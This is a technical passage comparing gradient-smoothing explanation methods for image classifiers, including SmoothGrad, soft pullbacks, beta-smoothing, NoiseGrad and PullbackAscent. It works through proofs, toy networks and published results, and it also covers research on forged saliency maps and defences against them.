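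The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, which helps explain why the maps stop changing visibly after about 50. The first 50 backward passes cut the error to a seventh of its original size, and the next 50 cut it only to a tenth. Satkiewicz and colleagues avoid the repeated passes by softening the gates with a formula.

More samples reduce only this random error. They bring the map closer to the gradient of s_σ, so any speckle in that gradient remains no matter how many samples one takes.

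### Stability under small changes to the image

A larger σ makes the map more stable. Wang and colleagues prove that if the absolute value of the score never exceeds F, the SmoothGrad maps of two images differ by at most

2F/σ²

times the distance between the images. Doubling the noise scale therefore cuts the limit to a quarter. The theorem assumes that one has the exact average and not a sample of 50. It also needs a bounded output, such as a probability, whereas the logit of a ReLU network can usually grow without limit.

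Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar result that covers logits, because it assumes instead that the gradient's length is at most G. They bound the smoothed gradient's rate of change by G/(2σ). This bound depends on G and σ in the right way, but its constant is slightly too small. For s(x) = |x|, where G = 1, the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of 0.8/σ near zero, which exceeds the bound of 0.5/σ.

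Wang and colleagues' guarantee is weak for photographs. Suppose the output is a probability, so F = 1, and σ is 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee then limits the change in the map to 50 times the distance between the two images. Brightening every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by one grey level moves it a distance of about 1.5, so under the theorem the map could change by up to 76. But Stein's lemma already limits the length of each map to about 0.8·F/σ = 4, so no two maps can be more than 8 apart. The theorem adds information only for changes much smaller than one grey level per pixel.

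Wang and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. They attacked explanations by searching for small changes to an image that altered its explanation map but not the predicted class. They tested a 20-layer residual network on two sets of small photographs and ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. Maps from SmoothGrad and from a version of it that uses uniform noise changed less than maps from raw gradients and Integrated Gradients on most measures, especially on ImageNet. In another test, on 200 ImageNet images, they designed the changes to alter only the raw gradient. These changes affected Integrated Gradients more than they affected either smoothed method.

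### Choosing the noise scale

If σ is too small, the average gates are close to 0 or 1 and the noise in the map returns. If it is too large, the map describes how the classifier responds to images it never receives in use. Even the recommended settings produce copies that are far from the photograph the map is supposed to explain. An image has many thousands of pixels, so the total size of the random changes is almost the same in every copy. At 20% noise, practically every copy is about a fifth as far from the photograph as an all-black image is from an all-white one.

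Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, try to give the choice a mathematical basis. They treat smoothing as convolution with a kernel, a function that integrates to 1 and narrows to a spike as its width goes to zero. The sampled average converges to the gradient of the smoothed network. The kernel determines this limit, and the sampling distribution affects only the speed of convergence. They choose the width so that 90% or 95% of the noise values are smaller than the gap between the mean and the maximum of the data. If pixels range from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5, this gives a σ of 0.30 or 0.26, which is more noise than Smilkov and colleagues recommended. The rule also replaces one free number with another, the confidence level, which comes from statistical convention.

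In a comparison of five kernels on four measures, no kernel was best overall. Two of the kernels, called hyperbolic and sigmoid, are the same curve at different widths, so they become identical once the confidence rule sets the width. Their scores for how well the maps located objects still differed by up to 0.008. With noise on the pixels, the Gaussian kernel scored 0.011 higher than the rectangular kernel on this measure, so some of the differences between kernels may be due to chance.

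In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), from the same group, trace the remaining speckle to noise that pushes pixel values outside the possible range. With σ at 20% of the range, the noise pushed out 12.62% of the pixel values in 1,000 ImageNet images, and every image was affected. Their method, AdaptGrad, sets σ for each pixel in proportion to the distance from its value to the nearer end of the range. At their recommended setting, σ is that distance divided by about 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets a σ of 0.22, a dark pixel with a value of 0.1 gets 0.04, and a black or white pixel gets no noise.

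AdaptGrad's maps show more detail in the examples Zhou and colleagues print. They also score slightly higher for sparseness, the degree to which a few pixels dominate the map. On VGG16, the raw gradient scored 0.542, SmoothGrad 0.533 and AdaptGrad 0.561. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such measures evaluate an explanation only indirectly.

The comparison does not establish that out-of-range values cause the speckle, because the two methods also differ in how much noise they add. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, AdaptGrad's average σ is about 0.11, roughly half of SmoothGrad's 0.2. A fairer test would compare them at equal average noise. Keeping values in range also does not make the noisy copies realistic, since a photograph covered in grain is still unlike most training images. And because AdaptGrad's noise depends on the image, it gives the gradient of a different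 smoothed function for each image rather than of one function for all images.

### Squared gradients and their variance

Two variants use the same noisy copies but summarise them differently. The squared version averages the squares of the gradients. VarGrad takes their variance, which equals the average square minus the square of the average. The three summaries can rank pixels in very different ways:

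| Gradient of a pixel at the noisy copies | SmoothGrad | Squared version | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every copy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 at half, 0 at half | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 at half, −1 at half | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Seo and colleagues show that VarGrad depends only on higher derivatives, not on the gradient at the image itself. This is because adding a linear function to the score shifts the gradient at every noisy copy of the image by the same amount, so the variance doesn't change. A purely linear classifier would therefore have a blank VarGrad map, even though its weights explain it completely.

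For a single neuron whose weight vector has length 1, the variance at pixel i is wᵢ²·Φ(z/σ)·(1 − Φ(z/σ)). The factor multiplying wᵢ² is 0.25 when z = 0 but only 0.02 when z = 2σ. VarGrad therefore highlights pixels that feed neurons close to switching on or off, and assigns small values to pixels that only feed a neuron far above its threshold.

Seo and colleagues found VarGrad's maps particularly sparse and visually comparable to those of other recent methods. They suggest that higher derivatives may be related to good explanations, but they could not test this because computing the terms of their series is intractable. Squaring is a simpler possible explanation for the sparsity, since it gives a pixel with ten times its neighbour's gradient a hundred times the value. Both variants also lose the gradient's sign, so their maps cannot be used as a direction in which to change an image.

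### Noise on the weights

*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the network instead of the image. It multiplies each weight by a random factor with mean 1, computes the gradient, and averages over many altered networks. The idea is that moving the boundary between classes has an effect similar to moving the image relative to it. FusionGrad adds noise to both, averaging over noisy images for each altered network. With 50 of each, the number Zhou and colleagues suggest in their axiomatic treatment, it needs 2,500 backward passes per map.

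For a single neuron, noise on the weights changes the pre-activation by an amount with standard deviation σ·√(Σ(wᵢxᵢ)²). A pixel with value 0 contributes nothing to this, and a bright one contributes a lot, so the amount of smoothing depends on the image. Unlike with input noise, the network receives a real photograph instead of a grainy one. However, the map then describes an average over altered networks that nobody trained or uses, rather than the original network.

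The evidence on whether adding noise to the weights helps is mixed. Bykov and colleagues report that NoiseGrad and FusionGrad significantly outperform the baseline methods on several criteria. In the AdaptGrad paper, Zhou and colleagues argue that NoiseGrad takes much more computation without substantially improving the pictures. In their tests, however, NoiseGrad's sparseness on ResNet50 matched the raw gradient's to four decimal places, as did its results on two other checks on a small network. Their weight noise was probably too small to change the maps much, so their comparison is weak evidence against NoiseGrad at higher noise levels.

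## How do smoothing the input and smoothing the backward pass differ?

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. A pullback uses the original image and carries the signal back through the linear map that the network applies there, treating the gates as fixed. A soft pullback does the same with gradual ReLU gates instead of hard ones, in the backward pass only. In the version by Satkiewicz and colleagues, a ReLU with pre-activation z passes back the fraction Φ(z/τ) of the signal, where the temperature τ sets the width of the gate. The two methods can give the same map in a network with one hidden layer, but they differ in deeper networks because SmoothGrad's noise opens and closes many gates together, while a soft pullback treats each gate separately.

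### One hidden layer

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, prove the link for a single ReLU neuron. They use the softplus function,

softplus_β(z) = (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz)),

which approaches the ReLU as β grows. Its slope is the gradual gate 1/(1 + e^(−βz)). For a neuron s(x) = ReLU(w·x), the theorem is

E[∇s(x − ε)] = ∇ softplus_{β/‖w‖}(w·x),

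where the noise ε has the density

p_β(ε) = β / (e^(βε/2) + e^(−βε/2))².

This is the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. The theorem holds for a weight vector of length 1 because the gate is open whenever the noise is smaller than z, and a logistic variable is smaller than z with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), which is exactly the slope of softplus. A weight vector of length 2 doubles the effect of the noise on the pre-activation, so it halves β. The result extends to a hidden layer of many neurons because their gradients add up, but each neuron then needs its own β.

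Dombrowski and colleagues note that the logistic density is close to a normal density with σ ≈ 1.74/β. With this σ, a neuron at z = σ has a gate of 0.85 under softplus and 0.84 under Gaussian noise, and the two gates differ by less than 0.02 at any z.

The proof has a small gap. It gives each pixel independent logistic noise and then assumes that the noise along the weight vector is also logistic. That is true only if the neuron depends on a single pixel, because a sum of independent logistic variables is not logistic. With many pixels of similar weight, the sum is nearly normal, and the average gate is closer to Φ than to the softplus gate. The two gates are so similar that this hardly matters in practice.

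### Forged explanations

The theorem was a step towards defending explanations against manipulation. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that someone can change an image almost invisibly so that its explanation turns into any chosen map, for example one that spells out "this explanation was manipulated". Their attack searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

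where h is the explanation map, hᵗ the target map, g the network's output and γ the weight on keeping that output unchanged. The search needs the derivative of the map, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network if the map is a gradient. They therefore ran the search on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, and then tested the finished image on the original network.

The attacks used 100 random ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods on VGG16. The manipulated maps closely resembled the target maps, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Results were comparable on three other architectures.

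Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. The gradient is at right angles to the surface of images that share the same output, so if that surface bends sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient a long way. A ReLU network's surface has kinks. For a softplus network, they prove that the gradient's direction changes by at most βC times the distance travelled along the surface, so halving β halves the limit. C contains products of the norms of all the layers' weight matrices and can be enormous in a deep network, so the theorem explains why a smaller β should help but not how much.

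β-smoothing defends against manipulated explanations by computing the explanation on a copy of the network with softplus activations and a β of about 1. Lowering β brought the map of a manipulated image back towards the original map, as did raising the noise scale of SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies. In 100 direct attacks on each kind of smoothing, both made the maps much harder to manipulate, by similar amounts. β-smoothing needed only one forward and one backward pass, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad.

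Most attacks on β-smoothed maps ran for 500 steps or fewer, while those on SmoothGrad ran for 1,500. β-smoothing resisted these attacks, but longer ones might have worked better.

### Average of a product, product of averages

The theorem by Dombrowski and colleagues covers only one layer, and for deeper networks they only observed that the maps look similar. Along each path from a pixel to the score, SmoothGrad averages the product of the gates over the noisy copies, while a soft pullback softens each gate first and then multiplies the results. The average of a product equals the product of the averages if the gates vary independently, and Satkiewicz and colleagues assume this when they motivate the soft pullback as an approximate average over nearby images. But a later neuron computes its pre-activation from the outputs of earlier ones, so the gates along a path are usually related.

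The following calculation is not from the papers. It uses one pixel and two ReLUs in a row, s(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x)), at x = 0. With SmoothGrad, half of the noisy copies of x are positive. Both gates are open for these copies and closed for the others, so the average gradient is 1/2. With a soft pullback, both pre-activations are 0, so each gate is 1/2 and the gradient is 1/4. For L ReLUs in a row, SmoothGrad still gives 1/2, while the soft pullback gives 2^(−L).

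β-smoothing falls between the two, because it also changes the forward pass. The first softplus turns 0 into ln(2)/β instead of 0, which opens the second gate to 2/3. The third gate is 3/4, and so on, so the product is 1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 ⋯ = 1/(L + 1) for any β.

| ReLUs in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Softplus in both passes | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
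| Soft pullback | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.001 |

The soft pullback can also err in the other direction, by sending a signal along a path that is closed for every image. One example is s(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − 2x). If x is positive, the inner gate is open, but the outer pre-activation is x − 2x = −x, which is negative, so the outer gate is closed. If x is negative, the inner gate is closed. The path through both gates is therefore never open, and SmoothGrad gives it no weight at any noise scale. At x = 0, the soft pullback gives it a weight of 1/4.

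### Long and short paths in residual networks

In a residual network, the signal can go through a block and its gates or take the skip connection around them, so some paths go through more half-open gates than others. If every path went through the same number, the soft pullback would just be a fainter map, and rescaling it for display would remove the difference.

Suppose ten blocks in a row each turn x into x + ReLU(x). There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, because a path can go through or around the ReLU gate in each block. At x = 0, the soft pullback halves a path's weight for each gate on it. SmoothGrad gives a weight of 1 to the path that avoids all ten gates and 1/2 to every other path, because all ten gates open for the same half of the noisy copies. The weighted average number of gates per path is 5.0 with SmoothGrad and 3.3 with the soft pullback. In a classifier, long and short paths carry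 different patterns back to the pixels, so this shift changes what the picture shows as well as its brightness.

ResNet50 is less extreme because each block applies a ReLU after the skip connection rejoins, so even the route around a block passes through one ReLU. The route through the block passes through two more. If both of these are near their thresholds, a soft pullback cuts that route's weight to about a quarter relative to the route around the block.

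Satkiewicz and colleagues see this reweighting as an advantage. They argue that softening favours strong paths, which run mostly through neurons with large activations, and they take the quality of their maps as a sign that the network does an important part of its computation along these paths. But a soft pullback also gives less weight to longer paths. A path with 20 gates of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.12, while a path with two gates of 0.5 gets 0.25, even though the neurons on the long path are all clearly active. How much this matters in a trained classifier depends on how strongly its gates are correlated, which we cannot determine from small examples.

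### Maps that are not the gradient of any function

With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad is the gradient of the blurred score. Gradients of smooth functions have a symmetry. The rate at which the first pixel's entry changes with the second pixel equals the rate at which the second pixel's entry changes with the first, because both are the same second derivative of one function. A soft pullback can break this symmetry, as another example worked out here shows. Take

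s(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)),

with x₁ positive and x₂ negative, and write G(t) for the soft gate Φ(t/τ). The forward pass is unchanged, so ReLU(x₂) is 0 and the outer pre-activation is x₁. The soft pullback is

v₁ = G(x₁)·G(x₁), v₂ = G(x₁)·G(x₂).

The first entry does not depend on x₂, so its derivative with respect to x₂ is 0. The derivative of the second entry with respect to x₁ is G′(x₁)·G(x₂), which is positive (for example, 0.038 at the point (1, −1) with τ = 1). Since these derivatives differ, no function has this map as its gradient.

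The asymmetry arises because the soft pullback softens only the backward pass. Some signal passes back through the closed gate of x₂, but the forward pass still sets ReLU(x₂) to zero, so x₂ has no effect on the outer gate. Using softplus in both passes restores the symmetry, since the map is then the gradient of the altered network's score. In a network with a single hidden layer, the soft pullback is also a gradient, because no later gate depends on the softened ones.

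An image that starts at (0, −1) returns there if we raise x₁ by 1, raise x₂ by 1, and then lower x₁ and x₂ by 1 again. The score changes that the soft pullback predicts along this loop add up to 0.11, while those predicted by the exact SmoothGrad average add up to 0. A soft pullback is therefore not, in general, the exact slope of a slightly smoother classifier. A method that adds up soft pullbacks along a path of images, as Integrated Gradients does with gradients, could also give different totals for different paths between the same two images.

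### Pixels and pre-activations

The noise scale σ is in units of pixel value, so one can judge it by comparing the noisy copies with the photograph. The temperature τ is in units of pre-activation and cannot be judged by eye this way. Satkiewicz and colleagues use τ = 0.6 for every ReLU in the network and mention separate temperatures for layers or neurons as future work. To match SmoothGrad, a soft gate in the first layer would need a temperature of σ‖w‖, which varies by neuron.

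The soft pullback depends on how the network's weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't affect the output. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's score for any image. SmoothGrad's map also stays the same, because it depends only on the scores. But a pre-activation of 0.6 becomes 6, and the soft gate goes from 0.84 to almost exactly 1. β-smoothing has the same weakness. Batch normalisation limits the problem by bringing pre-activations to a common scale, but it then applies a learned rescaling that can differ between channels.

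A physical unit does not make σ easy to choose either. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), which uses gradient maps to copy a classifier, reports that the best σ for MNIST's handwritten digits was 1,000 times the images' standard deviation. With that much noise, the digit is a negligible part of every noisy copy, so the map for a given class can hardly depend on which image it is meant to explain. In the same paper, no value of σ seemed to give a sharp map on CIFAR-10.

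Too high a temperature also makes the map independent of the image. As τ grows, every ReLU gate approaches 1/2, whatever its pre-activation. In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the map then approaches the product of the transposed weight matrices, multiplied by 1/2 for each layer of gates. SmoothGrad also becomes independent of the image as σ grows, but it can converge to a different map because its gates remain correlated with one another.

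### What happens to the forward pass

A soft pullback leaves every pre-activation and score unchanged, while the noise in SmoothGrad changes them. For example, a neuron with a pre-activation of 0 and a weight vector of length 1 outputs 0 for the photograph but 0.4σ on average for the noisy copies, because the ReLU cuts off the negative values. The higher average output raises or lowers the pre-activations of later neurons, depending on the signs of the weights.

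β-smoothing causes a similar shift, but it does so again at every layer. With β = 1, a chain of ten softplus functions turns an input of 0 into ln(11) = 2.4, while the average output of ten ReLUs in a row stays at 0.4σ. The softplus copy is also a network that nobody trained, and its predictions can differ from those of the original.

Satkiewicz and colleagues argue for softening only the backward pass because this keeps the original predictions and allows the width of the gates to be chosen for the explanation alone. Even a network with smooth gates may suppress a neuron almost completely if the gates are steep compared with the typical variation in pre-activations.

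| | SmoothGrad | Softplus in both passes | Soft pullback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the smoothing | σ, in pixel values | 1/β, in pre-activations | τ, in pre-activations |
| Forward pass | Original network, noisy images | Altered network, original image | Original network, original image |
| Gradient of some function | Yes, of the blurred score | Yes, of the altered network's score | Not in general |
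| Backward passes per map | One per noisy copy | One | One |

### The explanation gap

Any smoothing moves the map away from the gradient of the original score. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call the distance the explanation gap. They treat a smoothing method as if it replaced the network f with a smoother surrogate f̃, and define

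gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx,

taken over the data. The raw gradient uses no surrogate, so its gap is zero.

Because the surrogate is usually implicit, Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap indirectly, as the absolute difference between the expected frequency of the raw gradient and that of the explanation. A map's expected frequency is the average of its spatial frequencies weighted by their power, so grainier maps have higher values. The table gives their average estimates over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

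| Network | Expected frequency, raw gradient | Expected frequency, SmoothGrad | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLU, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Same design with softplus (β = 0.9), Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B16, a transformer, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

On the small ReLU network, SmoothGrad had the largest gap of the seven methods tested, slightly larger than that of Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a late layer. On the transformer, SmoothGrad changed almost nothing.

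The softplus network differs from β-smoothing because Mehrpanah and colleagues trained it with softplus from the start. Its raw gradient is smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network, and its gap is zero because the map describes the network that makes the predictions. Across four image datasets, a lower β consistently gave smoother gradients on average. This option is only open to someone who is still choosing a network, because the map of a softplus network does not explain a ReLU classifier already in use.

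The estimated gap can be small even when two maps differ greatly, so a small value does not establish that a map is faithful. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider it an advantage that shifts and rotations do not affect the estimate, but this means that a map moved from the dog to the empty lawn beside it could have an estimated gap of zero. Integrated Gradients had a gap of only 0.007 on the small ReLU network, although it multiplies the averaged gradients by the pixels' differences from a baseline image, which can completely change the ranking of pixels.

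A large gap is not always a fault, either. Replacing the weights (3, −1) of the earlier two-pixel model with (1, 1) gives a squared distance of 8 but doesn't change the model's output on natural images.

Mehrpanah and colleagues did not measure soft pullbacks. Their definition would need to change first, because a soft pullback is generally not the gradient of a surrogate function. One could instead compare the raw gradient directly with the soft pullback.

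### Run times

Satkiewicz and colleagues timed the methods on a batch of ten images, using a computer with an NVIDIA RTX 4050 graphics card:

| Method | ResNet50 | PVT (transformer) | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.064 s | 0.067 s | 0.074 s |
| Soft pullback | 0.097 s | 0.092 s | 0.130 s |
| SmoothGrad | 2.632 s | 2.802 s | 3.349 s |

On ResNet50, the soft pullback took about one and a half times as long as the gradient, and SmoothGrad took 41 times as long. SmoothGrad's time grows with the number of noisy copies, so the gap would be much smaller with ten copies, as in the experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues. Averaging soft pullbacks over noisy images combines the two methods, and took 4.101 seconds on ResNet50.

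*Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) presents SmoothDiff, a method meant to get SmoothGrad's average with much less computation. SmoothDiff divides the calculation of the expected Jacobian (the average matrix of derivatives) across the network and smooths only the nonlinearities, since averaging does not change linear layers. Hill and colleagues report a speed-up of more than a hundredfold. If SmoothDiff needs at least one backward pass, the comparison is presumably with SmoothGrad using well over 100 noisy copies of the input, more than the usual 50.

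Averaging each layer separately brings back the problem of correlated gates. In ReLU(ReLU(x)) at x = 0, even exact averages for the two layers multiply to 1/4. Such a method can reach SmoothGrad's 1/2 only if it also accounts for the gates opening together.

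## What does repeating the step add?

A backward pass, smoothed or not, gives a direction in which to change the image. Ascent takes a step in that direction, runs a new backward pass on the altered image, and steps again. With plain gradients and a step size μ, each step is

x ← x + μ∇s(x).

This is the activation maximisation of Erhan and colleagues. Each new gradient reflects the gates that earlier steps have opened or closed.

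The method needs a limit on the input, because the score often has no maximum. In the three-pixel network from the first worked example, moving along the gradient g never changes a gate, so each addition of g raises the score by 6. Erhan and colleagues fixed the norm of the input, and others keep the pixel values within the range of a real image.

### Why plain ascent gives noise

On a modern classifier, plain ascent produces an image full of fine patterns that strongly activate the neuron but mean nothing to people. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that tuning the step size did not prevent this. They relate the patterns to adversarial examples and trace part of them to strided convolutions and pooling, but say they do not fully understand the cause.

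The two-pixel model with weights (3, −1) shows one reason. In this model, natural images are those whose two pixels are equal. A step of length 1 along the gradient raises the score by √10, or about 3.2, whereas an equal step along (1, 1), which keeps the pixels equal, raises it by only 1.4. Gradient ascent therefore leaves the natural images at the first step and moves further from them with each later step.

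### How feature visualisation gets readable images

Feature visualisation is activation maximisation with restrictions that keep the image readable. Olah and colleagues describe three kinds.

Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, for example by blurring the image after each step. They weaken the noise but also real edges.

Random transformations slightly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each backward pass. The small shifts are called jitter. A checkerboard pattern that raises the score in one position may lower it when shifted by one pixel, so its effects tend to cancel over many steps. SmoothGrad uses the same kind of averaging, but with noise instead of shifts.

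Learned priors restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce. This gives the most photorealistic pictures, but it can be unclear which parts come from the classifier and which from the generative model.

Olah and colleagues also changed the coordinates in which the ascent takes place. Instead of pixels, they adjusted the strengths z of the image's spatial frequencies,

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

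where F⁻¹ turns frequencies into pixels and w gives each frequency a weight. A plain gradient step on z multiplies each frequency of the pixel gradient by w², once because w scales the gradient and once because it scales z on the way back to pixels. If w is one over the frequency, a pattern ten times finer grows a hundred times more slowly. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps pushing for them. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the change only speeds up the ascent or also leads it to different images.

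Their full method combined these coordinates with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scale changes of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. For neurons in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, it produced images that are much easier to recognise than those from plain ascent. However, the restrictions contribute to this, so a readable image does not directly show what the gradient contains.

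A single picture can also give too narrow an idea of what a neuron responds to. When Olah and colleagues generated several images for one neuron at once and rewarded differences between them, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. An image generated from noise also doesn't explain why the neuron responded to a particular photograph.

### Feature accentuation

Hamblin, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, start the ascent from a photograph x₀ and penalise departures from it. They maximise

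s(T(x)) − λ‖h(T(x)) − h(T(x₀))‖,

where T is a random crop with added noise, h gives the outputs of a hidden layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both images get the same crop and noise. The search adjusts frequencies, as in feature visualisation, and averages over 16 random transformations at each step.

Hamblin, Fel and colleagues measure the distance to the photograph in an early hidden layer because pixel distance hardly penalises faint patterns. For example, an image with stripes that alternate between grey values of 0.50 and 0.52 differs from a plain image of either value in only half of its pixels. In pixel distance, it is therefore closer to both plain images than they are to each other. But the stripes stand out to a person, and the striped image is also the odd one out in early layers, which detect edges. With a pixel penalty, the researchers got faint patterns across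 the whole image. A penalty in an early layer concentrated the changes on the relevant objects, while one in a late layer filled the image with hallucinated objects.

The resulting image also depends on the strength of the penalty, λ. If λ is too large, the photograph barely changes, and if it is too small, little keeps the result close to the photograph. The useful range of λ differed between networks but was similar across images for a given layer of a network.

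The researchers tested whether the network processes the altered images the way it processes real ones. They accentuated 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes towards their own class in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). At each layer, they correlated the hidden outputs for these images with those for other photographs of the same class. Ordinary feature visualisations correlated poorly with real photographs. At suitable values of λ, accentuated photographs correlated more highly with real ones than the real ones did with each other.

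This rules out one failure, in which the image excites the class neuron through a path in the network that no photograph activates. But the result is partly due to the method, which starts from a photograph and keeps the activations in an early layer close to those the photograph produces. An image can also score higher than a real photograph just by being more typical, as an average face resembles most faces more than two random faces resemble each other. The test therefore does not show that the network relied on the accentuated feature in the original photograph. Hamblin, Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment with people and a check with randomised weights.

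They used the method to study mistakes. InceptionV1 classified one photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and the accentuated version suggested that it had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the side of the truck. One could check this by covering the curtain and seeing whether the truck score drops.

### PullbackAscent

PullbackAscent, the method of Satkiewicz and colleagues, also starts from a photograph, but it has no penalty, random transformations or special coordinates. It changes the direction of the step instead:

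1. Run the classifier on the image and compute the soft pullback v from the score of the chosen class.
2. Scale v to length 1.
3. Add 20 times the result to the image.
4. Repeat with a new soft pullback at the altered image, for five steps in total.
5. Subtract the original photograph from the final image and use the difference as the explanation.

Most of their pictures use ten steps instead of five. GradientAscent, their baseline, is the same procedure with the plain gradient.

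The soft pullback uses a temperature of 0.3 for max pooling. Each position in a pooling block receives a share of the signal proportional to exp(z/0.3), where z is its value. For example, if the values are 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the shares are 0.55, 0.39, 0.04 and 0.02 instead of the usual 1, 0, 0 and 0. Satkiewicz and colleagues use the pullback without softening for PVT, whose gates are already gradual.

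A step of length 20 makes a visible but not huge change to the image. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes each value by about 0.05. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, that is about 7 of 256 grey levels per step, or at most 33 after five steps. If the change were concentrated on one object, that object's pixels would change more.

Repeating the step can bring out a pattern that a single pullback shows only faintly. A neuron with a pre-activation of −0.6 passes back 16% of the signal at a temperature of 0.6, so the first step adds a little of its pattern to the image. If each step raises its pre-activation by 0.6, the share grows to 50%, 84% and then 98%. Under GradientAscent, the neuron's gate is closed, so its pattern gets no weight unless other changes to the image open the gate. This fits the reason Satkiewicz and colleagues give for the method,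 that a photograph may activate a feature only partially.

Adding up five directions also averages them. A pattern common to all five becomes five times as large, while unrelated speckle becomes only about √5 ≈ 2.2 times as large. However, GradientAscent should benefit from this too, so averaging alone can't explain why its results still look noisy.

### Does the score actually rise?

Satkiewicz and colleagues justify the direction with one line of algebra. If the score is v·x, and the linear map stays fixed during the step, then

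v·(x + αv) = v·x + α‖v‖²,

which is higher for any positive α. With v scaled to length 1, the predicted rise is α‖v‖.

The formula leaves out the bias term, which affects the score itself. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) compared gradient times input with the class score for 20 classes in several networks. The two agreed closely at most hidden layers, but much less at the pixels. Leaving out the bias doesn't affect the predicted rise, since a constant cancels when one subtracts the score before the step from the score after it.

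A more serious problem is that a large step changes which gates are open. Take a one-pixel image with the score s(x) = ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1). At x = 0.5 the score is 0.5 and the slope is 1, so a step of 1 would raise the score to 1.5 if the slope stayed constant. But the second gate opens at x = 1, and the score falls to 0. Recomputing the direction afterwards lets the next step go back, but it does not guarantee that a given step raises the score.

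The algebra also applies to the exact pullback, while the method uses the softened one. For a very small step α, the score of a ReLU network changes by α·(g·v), where g is the true gradient, and this can be negative. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, give toy problems that help to show why a direction with a negative g·v may still be useful. Here is a version of one of them with plain ReLUs and a single pixel between −1 (black) and 1 (white):

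s(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−0.2x).

The score has its highest peak, 1, at white and a lower peak, 0.2, at black. From x = −0.5, gradient ascent goes to black and stops. At a temperature of 0.6, the soft pullback at x = −0.5 is 0.20 − 0.2·0.57 = 0.09, which points towards white. Repeating this step first lowers the score from 0.1 to 0 and then raises it to 1. But from a pixel darker than about −0.7, the soft pullback also leads to black.

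Linse and colleagues' method, ProxyGrad, leaves the forward pass unchanged but lets every closed ReLU pass back a fixed fraction of the signal, called the slope. The table compares the slope they used for most of their pictures with PullbackAscent's soft gate.

| Pre-activation | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ProxyGrad, slope 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 1 | 1 |
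| Soft gate, temperature 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

ProxyGrad reaches neurons that are far from switching on, but its gate still jumps at zero.

Satkiewicz and colleagues do not report the class score before and after ascent. They test the explanations with benchmarks and judge the altered images by eye. Measuring the score would take one extra forward pass per image. GradientAscent may well raise it more, since adversarial attacks show that patterns that look meaningless can raise a class score efficiently.

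Linse and colleagues did measure it for their method. They started from noise on a grey background, took steps of length 25 along the normalised direction in ResNet18, and read off the score from the original ReLU network. The approximate averages were:

| Steps | Restrictions | Gradient | ProxyGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | Slight blur and rotation | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | None | 300 | 330 |
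| 500 | Slight blur and rotation | 100 | 130 |

The gradient is the steepest direction only for very small steps. Over ten large steps, Linse and colleagues got higher scores with a modified backward pass than with plain gradients. When they changed the ReLUs in both passes, the images tended to score lower than those from plain gradients. The result for the modified backward pass is the closest evidence that PullbackAscent could also raise the score, although they used a different gate and did not start from photographs.

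### What the altered images look like

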